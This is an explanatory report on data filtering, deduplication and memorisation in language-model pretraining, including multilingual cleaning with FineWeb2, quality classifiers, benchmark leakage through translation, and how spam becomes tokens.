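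It is hard to say when developers might close this gap. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If its training runs also grew fourfold every year, a 10,000-fold increase would take between six and seven years. But total spending covers much more than one training run, and a dollar may buy more computation each year. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which would still be a tenth of the computation needed.

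For now, developers have good reason to filter their training data. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes training several sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets. The models did significantly better on eight tasks when trained on filtered text than on a random selection. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the Allen Institute for AI still used rules to remove short, repetitive and non-English documents for its recent model.

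Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats filtering as an efficiency gain that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. The results of Mohri and colleagues suggest that this gain shrinks as computation grows and eventually becomes a loss. A developer would therefore loosen the filters gradually, well before reaching 10³⁰ operations. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work on models of images and text, which also found that the best filter strictness depends on the training budget.

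### What "unfiltered" leaves out

The unfiltered text had already been through the extractor resiliparse, so Mohri and colleagues tested whether a developer needs to reject documents after extraction. They did not test whether a large model could do without an extractor, which gave the clearest gains of any cleaning step in the English experiments.

The small samples also contain little repeated boilerplate. A sample of 670 million tokens is about one part in 360,000 of the full pool, so a cookie notice that appears on a million pages would turn up about three times. A model trained on the whole of Common Crawl would see it a million times per pass. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that their samples contain fewer duplicates but don't expect this to change their general conclusions.

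After about 100 passes over the same text, the loss sometimes began to rise again, even though Mohri and colleagues had tuned a setting that limits overfitting. They warn that the unfiltered text may never overtake the filtered text if it needs that many passes to do so.

The experiments also tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models today use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some parameters for each token and may be less stable on noisy data. The experiments stopped after pretraining and used text from before 2023, which contains little writing by AI.

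### What do quality classifiers improve?

Because Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss, their experiments may understate how much filters improve test scores. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) studied quality classifiers that learn to distinguish a small collection of good text from ordinary web text. They found that loss and test scores can disagree, so that one improves while the other gets worse.

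Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on the web documents that a classifier scored highest, always with enough text to avoid repeats. Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But it did not reliably help the models predict the good text that the classifier had learned from. For most collections, the loss on that text fell with mild filtering, then rose as the filter became stricter. For two collections, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter.

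This happens because the classifier's score depends on the ratio of a document's probability in the good collection to its probability on the ordinary web. The filter therefore favours the part of the good collection that least resembles the web, and models get worse at predicting the rest of the collection. In these experiments, the favoured part was also closest to the test questions.

The effect was strong enough that a model trained on filtered web text outscored one trained on the "good" text used to build the filter. Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to select the best 20% of a web corpus as their good text. They trained a second classifier on that text and used it to select the top 1% of the corpus. The model trained on the 1% selection scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for the model trained on the 20% selection.

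Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether one dataset is cleaner than another. A model trained on the clean dataset should have a lower loss on the dirty one than a model trained on the dirty one. A perfectly trained model could never pass this test, because the best training data for predicting dirty text is dirty text, but real models can pass because clean text is easier to learn from.

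When the researchers dirtied text by shuffling the tokens in some documents, the cleaner versions mostly passed. Datasets selected by a quality classifier did not show this pattern, which suggests the classifier mainly selects for style or subject. With the shuffled text, clean data helped in a narrower range of cases as the number of training tokens grew. This agrees with Mohri and colleagues' finding that long training reduces the benefit of filtering.

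### False statements

More computation does not help a model ignore false statements that look exactly like true ones. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn it, because nothing in the preceding words marks the statement as junk. Mohri and colleagues therefore checked how often web pages contradict known answers. They took questions from four MMLU subjects, found documents with matching keywords and used the language model GPT-5 mini to classify them.

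| Subject | Average number supporting the answer | Average number refuting it |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting documents outnumber refuting ones by at least 12 to 1. But this ratio comes from exam questions with rare keywords, which few people spread rumours about. It could be much lower for miracle cures or election fraud.

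Mohri and colleagues also calculate how much a filter could help. They assume that a trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text. If the correct answer's share is P, and the filter keeps a fraction *f* of the false statements and *t* of the true ones, the loss falls by

−ln(P + (1 − P) × *f*/*t*).

P is about 0.94 among the astronomy documents that support or refute the answer. A perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.07 nats, and a filter that kept 3% of the false statements and 2% of the true ones would raise it by 0.03 nats. On a subject where half the statements are false, a perfect filter would lower the loss by 0.69 nats. Filtering for truth therefore helps most where falsehoods are common, provided that the filter can detect them, which a filter based on style may not be able to do.

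Developers may also want to filter out accurate but dangerous information to keep a model from learning it, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* gives no reason against this kind of filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that when researchers filtered out a subject, models improved more slowly on it as training computation increased.

### Viral posts and "brain rot"

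Further training on little but fluent, trivial text can harm a finished model. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four chat models on posts from Twitter, now X. Their junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and other interactions. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no interactions. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens. The models were trained on it three times and were then given a short round of training on instructions.

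The table gives results for Meta's Llama 3 8B. The first score is accuracy on harder school science questions when the model is told to reason step by step. The second measures how well the model finds and combines information in long texts. The third measures how harmful the model's answers to dangerous requests are, so lower is better.

| Text used for further pretraining | Science questions | Long texts | Harmfulness |
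|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary web text (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Control posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk posts, 80% control posts | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Junk posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Junk posts did the most damage on all three measures, but much of that damage was not specific to viral content. Scores on the science questions fell 20 points after retraining on junk posts and about half as much after retraining on ordinary web text, so retraining a finished chat model on raw text does harm in itself. On long texts, random posts caused a fall about three-quarters as large as junk posts did.

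Many of the wrong answers came from a change in how the model responded. The model trained on junk posts answered without any reasoning in three-quarters of its failures on the science questions. The share was only 30% for a model trained on posts selected for being short, so brevity alone does not explain the change. Xing and colleagues also compared popular posts with ignored ones, regardless of length, and found that the popular posts lowered science scores by 16.6 points.

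The damage was hard to reverse. Xing and colleagues further trained the model on up to 50,000 instruction examples, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk posts, but its score on the science questions remained 17.3 points below the original model's.

The larger Llama 3 70B also lost about 5 points on the same questions when it answered without step-by-step reasoning, compared with about 6 for the 8B model. Xing and colleagues report no results for the 70B model retrained on control posts, so some of its loss may again come from the retraining itself.

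These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues, whose models were trained on junk and useful text together from the start. The "brain rot" experiments took models that were already trained and trained them further on posts alone. When junk made up 20% of the posts, the scores hardly differed from those with control posts alone. The effect also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. At a tenth of the usual rate, the gap between junk and control posts on long texts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3, although the model also learned less from the posts. The experiments therefore give developers reason to be careful about the text they use to update a finished model, but they are weaker evidence about viral posts scattered through a large pretraining corpus.

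### Why noise can still make a large model fail

A large model can tolerate junk only if its training stays stable, and larger models diverged more often in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. But the noise in those experiments was very different from that used by Mohri and colleagues. The most disruptive kind in Zhang's experiments was a handful of distinct tokens scattered through good documents, whereas Mohri's team added separate junk documents with a far more varied vocabulary. A model can distinguish such documents from good ones after a few words.

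A model's shape may also matter, since adding layers caused far more divergence than adding width. Mohri and colleagues' model with 1 billion parameters has 17 layers, one fewer than their model with 330 million, so most of its added capacity comes from width. A much deeper model might diverge on the same text before it could benefit from its size, unless its developers added a safeguard such as QK-layernorm.

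## Does cleaning help in languages other than English?

Cleaning improves models in most of the larger languages tested, if developers adapt the rules to each language. In six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Turkish, filtering documents raised average scores by 1 to 4 points out of 100. There is less evidence for small languages, and some of it is negative. Models trained on a carefully collected Basque corpus did no better than models trained on noisy web crawls.

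### Why English rules fail elsewhere

Many cleaning rules count words. English puts spaces between words, but Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not. If a Thai magazine published the 600-word article on pruning apple trees, a program that splits text at spaces might find only 40 very long "words". A common rule against documents with fewer than 50 words would then reject the article.

RefinedWeb's line rules have similar problems, and its developers say that other languages would need adapted versions. The rule against single-word lines could delete a whole Chinese sentence if the program separates words at spaces. The rule against capital letters has no effect in Chinese or Thai, which don't have capital letters, and the rules for stock phrases don't catch their equivalents in languages other than English.

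The normal values of the text measures used in cleaning also differ between languages. Chinese words have fewer characters on average than English words, and German words have more, so no single limit on average word length suits all three. Thai writers usually end a sentence with a space, so a rule that requires most lines to end in punctuation would flag good Thai prose as junk.

In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) considered applying FineWeb's English filter limits unchanged to nine test languages. They ruled out any set of limits that would make a single filter remove over 75% of the text in some language, or that would remove nothing. The English limits failed this check for two of the three groups of filters.

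### One recipe for a thousand languages

FineWeb2 starts from text that trafilatura extracted from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and its developers calculate most of the settings from each language's own statistics. The first setting is the confidence score that a document needs from the language identifier GlotLID. Many datasets use one cutoff for every language, but typical scores vary, especially where a language has a close relative. FineWeb2 sets the cutoff one standard deviation (σ) below the language's median score and keeps it between 0.3 and 0.9:

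cutoff = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − σ)).

The cutoff for Arabic is 0.88, which removes about 5% of documents. The cutoff for Swahili is the minimum of 0.3, which still removes 64%. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on text selected with different cutoffs. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100, the Swahili model's score rose from 8.8 with no cutoff to 10.9 with a cutoff of 0.3. The Arabic model's score rose from 14.9 to 15.4.

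The smaller differences may be due to chance. In Turkish, a cutoff that removed 6.1% of documents gave a score of 9.3, and one that removed 6.6% gave 10.2. Such a small change in the data is unlikely to explain a 0.9-point gap.

Next, MinHash finds groups of near-identical documents within each language and keeps one from each group. Comparing documents by their words requires a word splitter for every language. Where none existed, the developers used one from a related language, such as the Italian splitter for Sicilian.

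The filters come after that. Penedo and colleagues trained 207 models to compare ways of converting English limits into limits for other languages, and chose a different method for each group of filters:

- For punctuation and line length, the limit cuts off the most extreme 10% of the language's Wikipedia.
- For word length and non-alphabetic words, the limit removes the same share of the language's Wikipedia as the English limit removes of English text.
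- For repetition, the limit is as many standard deviations from the language's average as the English limit is from the English average, measured on web text.

Each document must also contain at least two of the language's stop words, which the developers took from word counts in that language's Wikipedia. This filter failed for Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million native speakers. The Dagbani corpus came to two terabytes, more than the final German corpus, and most of it was English and German. The filter had removed very little because its stop-word list was full of English words. Small Wikipedias often contain English boilerplate and articles copied from English for later translation. After the developers removed this material and rebuilt the list, the filter rejected over 99% of the supposed Dagbani text.

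For small languages there is one more filter, based on words that rarely occur in other languages. At least 85% of a word's occurrences, across all the languages in a reference collection, must be in the language concerned. The filter keeps a document if it contains even one such word. About a third of some 1,900 languages needed it, because more than 10% of their documents had none of these words. Native speakers checked 2,000 documents in each of three languages:

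| Language | In the right language before | In the right language after | Genuine documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

The filter works well for Bavarian, but almost all of the Moroccan Arabic corpus is still in other languages or other varieties of Arabic after filtering. Penedo and colleagues blame the language identifier's training data, which represents Moroccan Arabic poorly.

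The final step partly reverses the deduplication. In French and most of the other languages the developers checked, the filters rejected documents that had appeared only once, and those with the most copies, more often than documents with a moderate number of copies. The developers therefore repeat documents up to ten times, with the most repeats going to documents whose original number of copies had the lowest rejection rates.

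### Gains by language

To measure these steps, Penedo and colleagues tried 197 tests and kept the 84 that gave steady enough results for small models. The table gives average scores for models trained on 350 billion tokens, on the same scale as before. Each column adds one step to the previous column.

| Language | Language label and cutoff | Deduplication | Filters | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
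| Arabic | 21.7 | 22.1 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| French | 18.3 | 18.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Russian | 18.6 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Turkish | 18.2 | 19.3 | 20.7 | 22.1 |

Filtering helped in all six languages, by 2.0 points on average. Repeating documents added 1.4 points and deduplication only 0.5. But reading comprehension scores fell when the filters were added in Thai (from 17.0 to 16.2) and Turkish (from 17.8 to 15.5), and recovered only when documents were repeated. Average scores in these two languages still rose because the models got better at other tasks, such as choosing a plausible ending to a passage.

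The FineWeb2 recipe also worked in languages that weren't used to design it. After 100 billion tokens of training, FineWeb2 models outscored models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl text by 3.1 points in German, 2.4 in Indonesian, 4.9 in Italian, 5.7 in Japanese and 4.0 in Vietnamese. The unfiltered text had already been through an extractor and a language identifier, so these gains are in addition to any from extraction. FineWeb2's filters keep or reject whole documents, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of cookie notices inside good pages.

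A cleaned dataset can be worse than unfiltered text. In Japanese, a model trained on the second release of HPLT scored 13.6, compared with 16.1 for unfiltered Common Crawl and 21.8 for FineWeb2. HPLT also draws on the Internet Archive, so its cleaning may not be the only cause of the low score. FineWeb2 gave better results than earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, but some datasets made for a single language, often by native speakers, did better still.

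### Choosing pages with a classifier

FineWeb2's rules mostly reject documents that look abnormal, but a classifier can also select the most informative documents. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) did this for Arabic, Chinese, Danish, French and German in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*. For each language, they collected up to 80,000 examples of good text, including exam questions, prompts with answers and chat conversations, and an equal number of random FineWeb2 documents. The multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa turned the first 512 tokens of each document into a list of numbers, which a small neural network used to learn to tell the two groups apart. Because the score depends only on those first 512 tokens, junk further down a long page doesn't affect it.

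Researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 119 billion tokens. A model trained on only the top-scoring 10% of documents in Chinese, French or German could match the MMLU exam score of a model trained on unfiltered data after as little as 15% of the training.

The models scored barely above guessing, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. After full training, the French models scored 27.1% without the classifier and 29.0% with it, compared with 25% for guessing. The text the classifier selected also raised the French score for choosing a passage's ending from 51.8% to 53.8%, but it lowered the score on Mintaka, a set of factual questions, from 7.1% to 4.4%.

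The gains were smaller in Arabic and Danish. Messmer and colleagues had less text in these languages, so they had to keep 56% of the Arabic documents and 65% of the Danish ones. They have released selections for 20 languages, all with a large presence on the web.

How well the classifiers work depends heavily on the examples of good text they learn from. When they learned only from Include, a collection of exam questions from many countries, the language models trained on the text they selected ranked below those trained without any classifier. The German part of Include is mostly questions from driving-licence tests.

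Smaller languages often lack enough good examples to train a quality classifier. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, therefore trained one classifier on many languages. Average accuracy in Spanish was 36.4% without a classifier, 37.5% with a Spanish one and 38.6% with the shared one. In Chinese, the figures were 40.2%, 41.9% and 42.4%. A classifier trained only on Nordic languages selected French text that gave a higher average than the text the French classifier selected. Turki and colleagues cannot tell whether the classifiers recognise good writing in any language or just formatting that the good examples share.

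An experiment on German helps separate the benefit of removing junk from the benefit of choosing informative pages. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) trained 350-million-parameter models on selections from the German part of FineWeb2, repeating the smaller selections to reach 100 billion tokens.

| Selection | Share of documents kept | Different tokens | Average score |
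|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no selection | 100 billion | 34.4 |
| Coherent text | 61% | 100 billion | 36.5 |
| Informative text | 9% | 65 billion | 38.0 |
| Educational text | 6% | 33 billion | 38.6 |
| All three | 5% | 28 billion | 39.2 |

The coherence filter is the closest to a junk filter, since it targets strings of unconnected words, broken HTML and fragments. It added 2.1 points. Also selecting for information and educational value added another 2.8 points, so more than half of the total gain came from choosing among coherent pages. Aynetdinov and colleagues built a separate token vocabulary for each selection. The strictest selection needed fewer tokens per word, so its model was trained on about 13% more words in the same number of tokens, which may account for part of the gain.

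Strict filtering does not always produce better text. The same team tested a selection that another group had made from the same German documents. The model trained on that selection scored 33.1, lower than the one trained on random documents. The team suspects that the other group used language models that were too weak to judge quality.

### The Basque experiment

Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022), in *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?*, found that cleaner text made little difference in Basque. They built the EusCrawl corpus from 33 websites, mostly news sites, and wrote a separate program to extract the text from each one. They compared it with Basque Wikipedia and the Basque parts of mC4 and CC100, two multilingual datasets filtered from Common Crawl. Native speakers rated 100 documents from each of EusCrawl, mC4 and CC100 without knowing their source.

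The researchers trained one RoBERTa model on each corpus. RoBERTa is an encoder, which learns by filling in hidden words and does not normally write text. They then trained each model further on labelled examples of five tasks, including finding names and judging whether a text is positive.

| Corpus | Tokens | Documents rated high quality | Average score on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| mC4 | 1,004 million | under 33% | 67.2 |
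| CC100 | 416 million | under 33% | 67.9 |
| EusCrawl | 423 million | 66% | 66.5 |
| Wikipedia | 66 million | not rated | 58.9 |

EusCrawl had at least twice the share of high-quality documents as the two noisy corpora, mC4 and CC100, but a slightly lower score. Artetxe and colleagues concluded that size and range of subjects matter more than quality. Two of the tasks used tweets, which have little in common with the news articles in EusCrawl. On the other three tasks, the average scores were 65.5 for mC4, 65.7 for CC100 and 65.9 for EusCrawl. EusCrawl's narrow range of subjects can therefore explain its lower overall score, but its cleaner text brought no clear advantage even on the tasks that suited it better.

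Repetition may be part of the reason. Each model processed about 130 billion tokens, which meant about 300 passes through EusCrawl or about 130 through mC4. As in the English experiments by Mohri and colleagues, removing junk may only have caused the remaining text to be repeated more often.

A later study of other European languages reached a similar result. For *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024) hired professional linguists to rate paragraphs from CC100, mC4, OSCAR and MaCoCu, which was collected directly from national web domains. Averaged over seven languages, acceptable running text made up 84% of MaCoCu and OSCAR, 79% of CC100 and 64% of mC4. The researchers then continued training XLM-RoBERTa on each corpus in Albanian, Croatian, Icelandic, Serbian and Slovenian, with one shared model for Croatian and Serbian.

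The models trained on CC100 did best on average, and those trained on OSCAR did worst. OSCAR was usually the smallest corpus, but when van Noord and colleagues compared the models early in training, before size could matter much, CC100 still did best and the other three corpora were about level. The models started from XLM-RoBERTa, which was originally trained on CC100, and this may have favoured that corpus. XLM-RoBERTa had also already been trained on all of these languages, so junk in the new data could do less harm than it would in a model trained from scratch.

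These studies do not directly contradict the gains from FineWeb2. They used encoders and gave them labelled examples of each task, which may make up for weaknesses from pretraining. Both teams warn that quality could matter more for models that generate text. The Swahili result is consistent with this, since discarding almost two-thirds of the documents improved a text-generating model. But that result concerns text in the wrong language, and boilerplate may have a different effect.

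### Text lost to filters

A filter that wrongly rejects 10% of documents still leaves hundreds of millions in German, but in a small language it can remove text that developers cannot replace. Artetxe and colleagues found that much of the good Basque text on the 33 websites they studied was missing from mC4 and CC100. Common Crawl had never collected some of it, and the filters had removed some of the rest.

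The word-list filter in FineWeb2 also discards genuine pages. It removed about four of the genuine Moroccan Arabic documents in a sample of only 35. It also rejected genuine Nigerian Pidgin pages, because Pidgin shares so much vocabulary with English that few words qualified for its list. The developers restored documents whose web addresses contained terms such as "pidgin", "naija" or ".ng", but Pidgin pages without such a term in their address could still be lost. Filters that keep only single-language pages can also discard pages containing a text and its translation, which are valuable for learning to translate.

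The text left after cleaning often comes from a narrow range of sources. In 70% of FineWeb2's 1,868 corpora, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Many languages have little other text online, but language identifiers trained mostly on religious text may also miss some of what exists.

Filters for offensive text can remove material about particular communities, even in English. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, applied four such filters to English sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people, 49% of those mentioning cisgender people and 99% of those mentioning Central Americans. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those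 mentioning cisgender people (5.7%).

These rates cover only flagged sentences, so they do not measure what share of all mentions the filters would remove. Two students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged, which suggests that most of the removals were unnecessary. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so that share could be lower in ordinary web text. Stranisci and colleagues did not test other languages.

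### Test questions that leak through translation

A filter can appear to improve a model because it kept more pages containing the test questions. Developers usually look for such leaks by searching the training text for long word sequences from the test, but this search misses translated questions.

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four finished chat models further on English data, to which they deliberately added 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the MMLU test questions translated into Arabic. They then gave the models the test in English.

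| Model | English MMLU without leaked questions | With all questions leaked in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |

All four scores rose steadily as the share of leaked questions grew. A method that looks for suspiciously confident predictions on the English questions detected the leak no better than chance. A second method, which tests whether a model has memorized the original positions of the answers, gave a clear signal mainly for Llama.

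Some of the gain may have come from practice with multiple-choice questions. The models with more leaked questions also had more training on that format, and Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing. Results were mixed on XQuAD, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, and Mistral's score collapsed when all the questions were leaked. Abbas and colleagues leaked the questions in a short, concentrated round of training. In pretraining, a few translated questions among billions of documents would probably have a much weaker effect.

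The risk of test questions leaking into the training data is greatest when classifiers learn from exam questions. Messmer and colleagues used MMLU, including professional translations, both as examples of good text and to test their models. They never trained the language models on those examples directly, but a classifier that favours exam-like pages could select web pages that contain the questions. The classifiers of Turki and colleagues learned from both MMLU and Include. On Include, their shared classifier raised the score by 4.0 points in Spanish but only 0.7 in Chinese, so the gains are not a consistent sign of a leak.

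Messmer and colleagues checked for leaked test questions in English and French by removing every document that shared a run of 13 words with a test. In English, this reduced their method's lead on MMLU from 3.7 points to 1.7. In French, the lead hardly changed, going from 1.9 points to 1.6. But their French search used only the French versions of the tests, so it would have missed an English copy of a question on a French page, or a French translation with different wording.

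## What do repeated templates and spam leave behind in a model?

A model trained on repeated templates and spam can learn to reproduce long passages word for word, and its vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read and write, can include many spam phrases. In 2021, a model trained on ordinary web text copied more than 1% of its unprompted output from long passages in the training data. Removing repeated text before training cut that share about tenfold. About two-fifths of the longer Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary refer to pornography or gambling.

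### Why templates are the most repeated text

A template sentence appears on every page of every site that runs the same software, while most sentences that a person writes appear on only one page. The dataset paper *The Pile* (2021) reports how often 13-word sequences occur in Common Crawl. The most common were rows of decorative symbols, which appeared up to 11 million times. An instruction from standard forum software, "select the forum that you want to visit from the selection below", appeared about 180,000 times.

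*What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which examines ten corpora, finds that the most frequent duplicate documents in OSCAR were all website boilerplate. One forum login notice was the entire text of 1.8 million documents, about 0.4% of the corpus. C4's makers had removed all exact duplicates, but the corpus still contained groups of pages generated from one template, such as a phone-number lookup site's pages, which differed only in the number.

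The Allen Institute for AI measured repetition on a larger scale when it built the training data for *Olmo 3*. Of 38.7 billion English web documents that had passed its filters, 67% were exact copies of others, partly because Common Crawl repeatedly visits the same pages. Of the remainder, 23% were near-copies, often differing only in a header or footer. The developers then searched inside the surviving documents for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes and removed 14% of the text. This search would miss the gardening page's 117-character cookie notice unless it sat between longer repeats.

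Some developers treat a very high number of copies as a warning sign. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, gives more weight to documents that had more copies, but caps the weight for very large groups of copies because these tend to be spam or boilerplate.

### Copied passages in a model's output

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) established the link between repetition and copying in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. They found a 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4. Google had already removed repeated paragraphs from that corpus, so the sentence presumably survived because the text around it varied. Passages of 50 or more tokens that also occurred elsewhere made up 7.2% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a collection of news pages.

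Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was machine-made. Two travel adverts, for example, differed only in the airports, countries, dates and number of weekly flights. A search for exact copies of whole documents would miss such a pair.

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4: the original, one without near-identical documents, and one without repeated passages. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of output tokens that belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data.

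| Training text | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-identical documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text. Removing repeated passages from the training data lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles by almost 3 points, while repeat runs of a smaller model varied by about 1 point.

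Copying was much more common when the prompt came from repeated text. Given the first 32 tokens of a training document that had near-copies, the model trained on the original C4 reproduced the continuation almost exactly over 40% of the time. Lee and colleagues also found copying in released models. In published samples from GROVER, a model that writes news articles, 1.4% of the tokens came from long passages in its training data. The figure was more than 5% for GPT-Neo, which EleutherAI trained on The Pile. The Pile includes some sources several times by design, which may have contributed to GPT-Neo's figure.

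These percentages are a poor measure of how often boilerplate appears in output. They include famous quotations as well as adverts, and Lee and colleagues noted that much of the copied text they saw was fairly harmless. They also exclude copied passages shorter than 50 tokens, such as a 23-word cookie notice.

### How many repeats does it take?

The number of copies it takes for a model to memorise a passage depends on the size of the model, the size of the corpus, when the copies appear and the test used for memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured this by inserting passages into filtered web text between 0 and 256 times, choosing at random which passages to repeat. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

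The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages after four copies, but its word-for-word recall improved only after 16. A single copy raised accuracy on some test questions. The larger model memorised text after fewer copies than the smaller one, in line with the earlier studies that *FictionalQA* (2025) summarises.

Wei and colleagues found that training on more text reduced memorisation, because the same number of copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. Putting the repeated text early also reduced it. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them, but when they came in the last quarter, it recalled more than if they had been spread throughout.

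Collecting more data or relying on the model to forget is unlikely to help much with templates. A licence or login notice makes up a roughly constant share of the web, so a developer who collects five times as many pages collects about five times as many copies. The model also has little chance to forget the copies because they appear throughout training. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters did much of its memorising early in training. The memorised code samples in that study often contained boilerplate.

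Licences are also the clearest example of template text that a model can reproduce word for word. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers prompted a partly trained version of OLMo-2-1B, an earlier Allen Institute model, with the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data. The model often produced the next 25 tokens exactly, especially when the document was a licence.

The researchers then picked 1,000 memorised sequences, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained the model again. The retrained model could still complete a significant fraction of them. Near-copies may explain this, since two versions of a licence can differ by only a name or a year. A model can also work out the wording from a general pattern. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) calls this reconstruction and gives chapter indexes as a typical case in ordinary text. A model that has learned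 how such lists continue can write the next lines of one it has never seen.

Developers can also change the training method instead of the data. *Apertus* (2025), a family of open multilingual models, was trained with Goldfish Loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model is never trained to predict a complete passage. Its developers inserted extracts from books up to 128 times, and neither the 8-billion- nor the 70-billion-parameter model recited them. However, OSCAR's login notice appears 1.8 million times, far more often than any extract in this test.

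### What repetition costs the rest of training

Memorising repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting everything else, and the damage is greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and varied only how many different documents made up that share, from a large set repeated a few times each to a tiny set repeated thousands of times.

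The smallest model, with 34 million parameters, did worst when about 50,000 tokens were repeated about 1,400 times. The largest, with 344 million, did worst when 4.5 million tokens were repeated about 155 times. Across the experiments, the worst setting raised the loss on new text by 1.0 to 4.2% compared with no repetition.

To convert these increases into wasted computation, Chudnovsky and colleagues trained six models without repetition and fitted a curve to their losses:

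L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317).

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and L is the loss in nats per token. Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so offsetting even a small increase in loss takes a lot more computation. For the 344-million-parameter model, the worst repetition raised the loss by roughly 0.08 nats, as much as removing a third of its training computation would have. The exact fraction is uncertain because the curve has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only six runs.

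Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that as the model fits the repeated documents more closely, it predicts everything else less well. They found a similar peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated data points, so the effect may not depend on how language models are built.

Cookie notices and menus are closer to a tiny set of text repeated very often, which usually did less damage. This agrees with the experiment on invented biographies, in which repetitive junk did not measurably harm the model's ability to store useful facts. A template used for a few hundred pages may do more harm. The most harmful number of repeats also fell as models grew, almost in inverse proportion to their size. Extending that trend to a model with 8 billion parameters gives about seven repeats, but such a model would be more than 20 times larger than any in the study.

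The amount of repeated text also matters. The passages Wei and colleagues inserted made up less than 0.1% of their training tokens, and the models' general test scores did not drop. Training on a carefully deduplicated corpus should therefore lose much less than a third of its computation to repetition.

### How a spam phrase becomes a token

Repetition also affects a model before training begins, because developers choose its tokens by counting what occurs often. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and joins the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token. It then recounts and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

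In an invented example, a spam template has put the five-character Chinese phrase *tian tian zhong cai piao* ("win the lottery every day"), written here with one syllable per character, into the sample 1,000 times. Elsewhere in the sample, *tian tian* ("every day") occurs 300 times, *cai piao* ("lottery") 200 times and *ni hao* ("hello") 900 times. For brevity, the example starts from whole characters rather than bytes.

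| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tian + tian | 1,300 | tiantian |
| 2 | cai + piao | 1,200 | caipiao |
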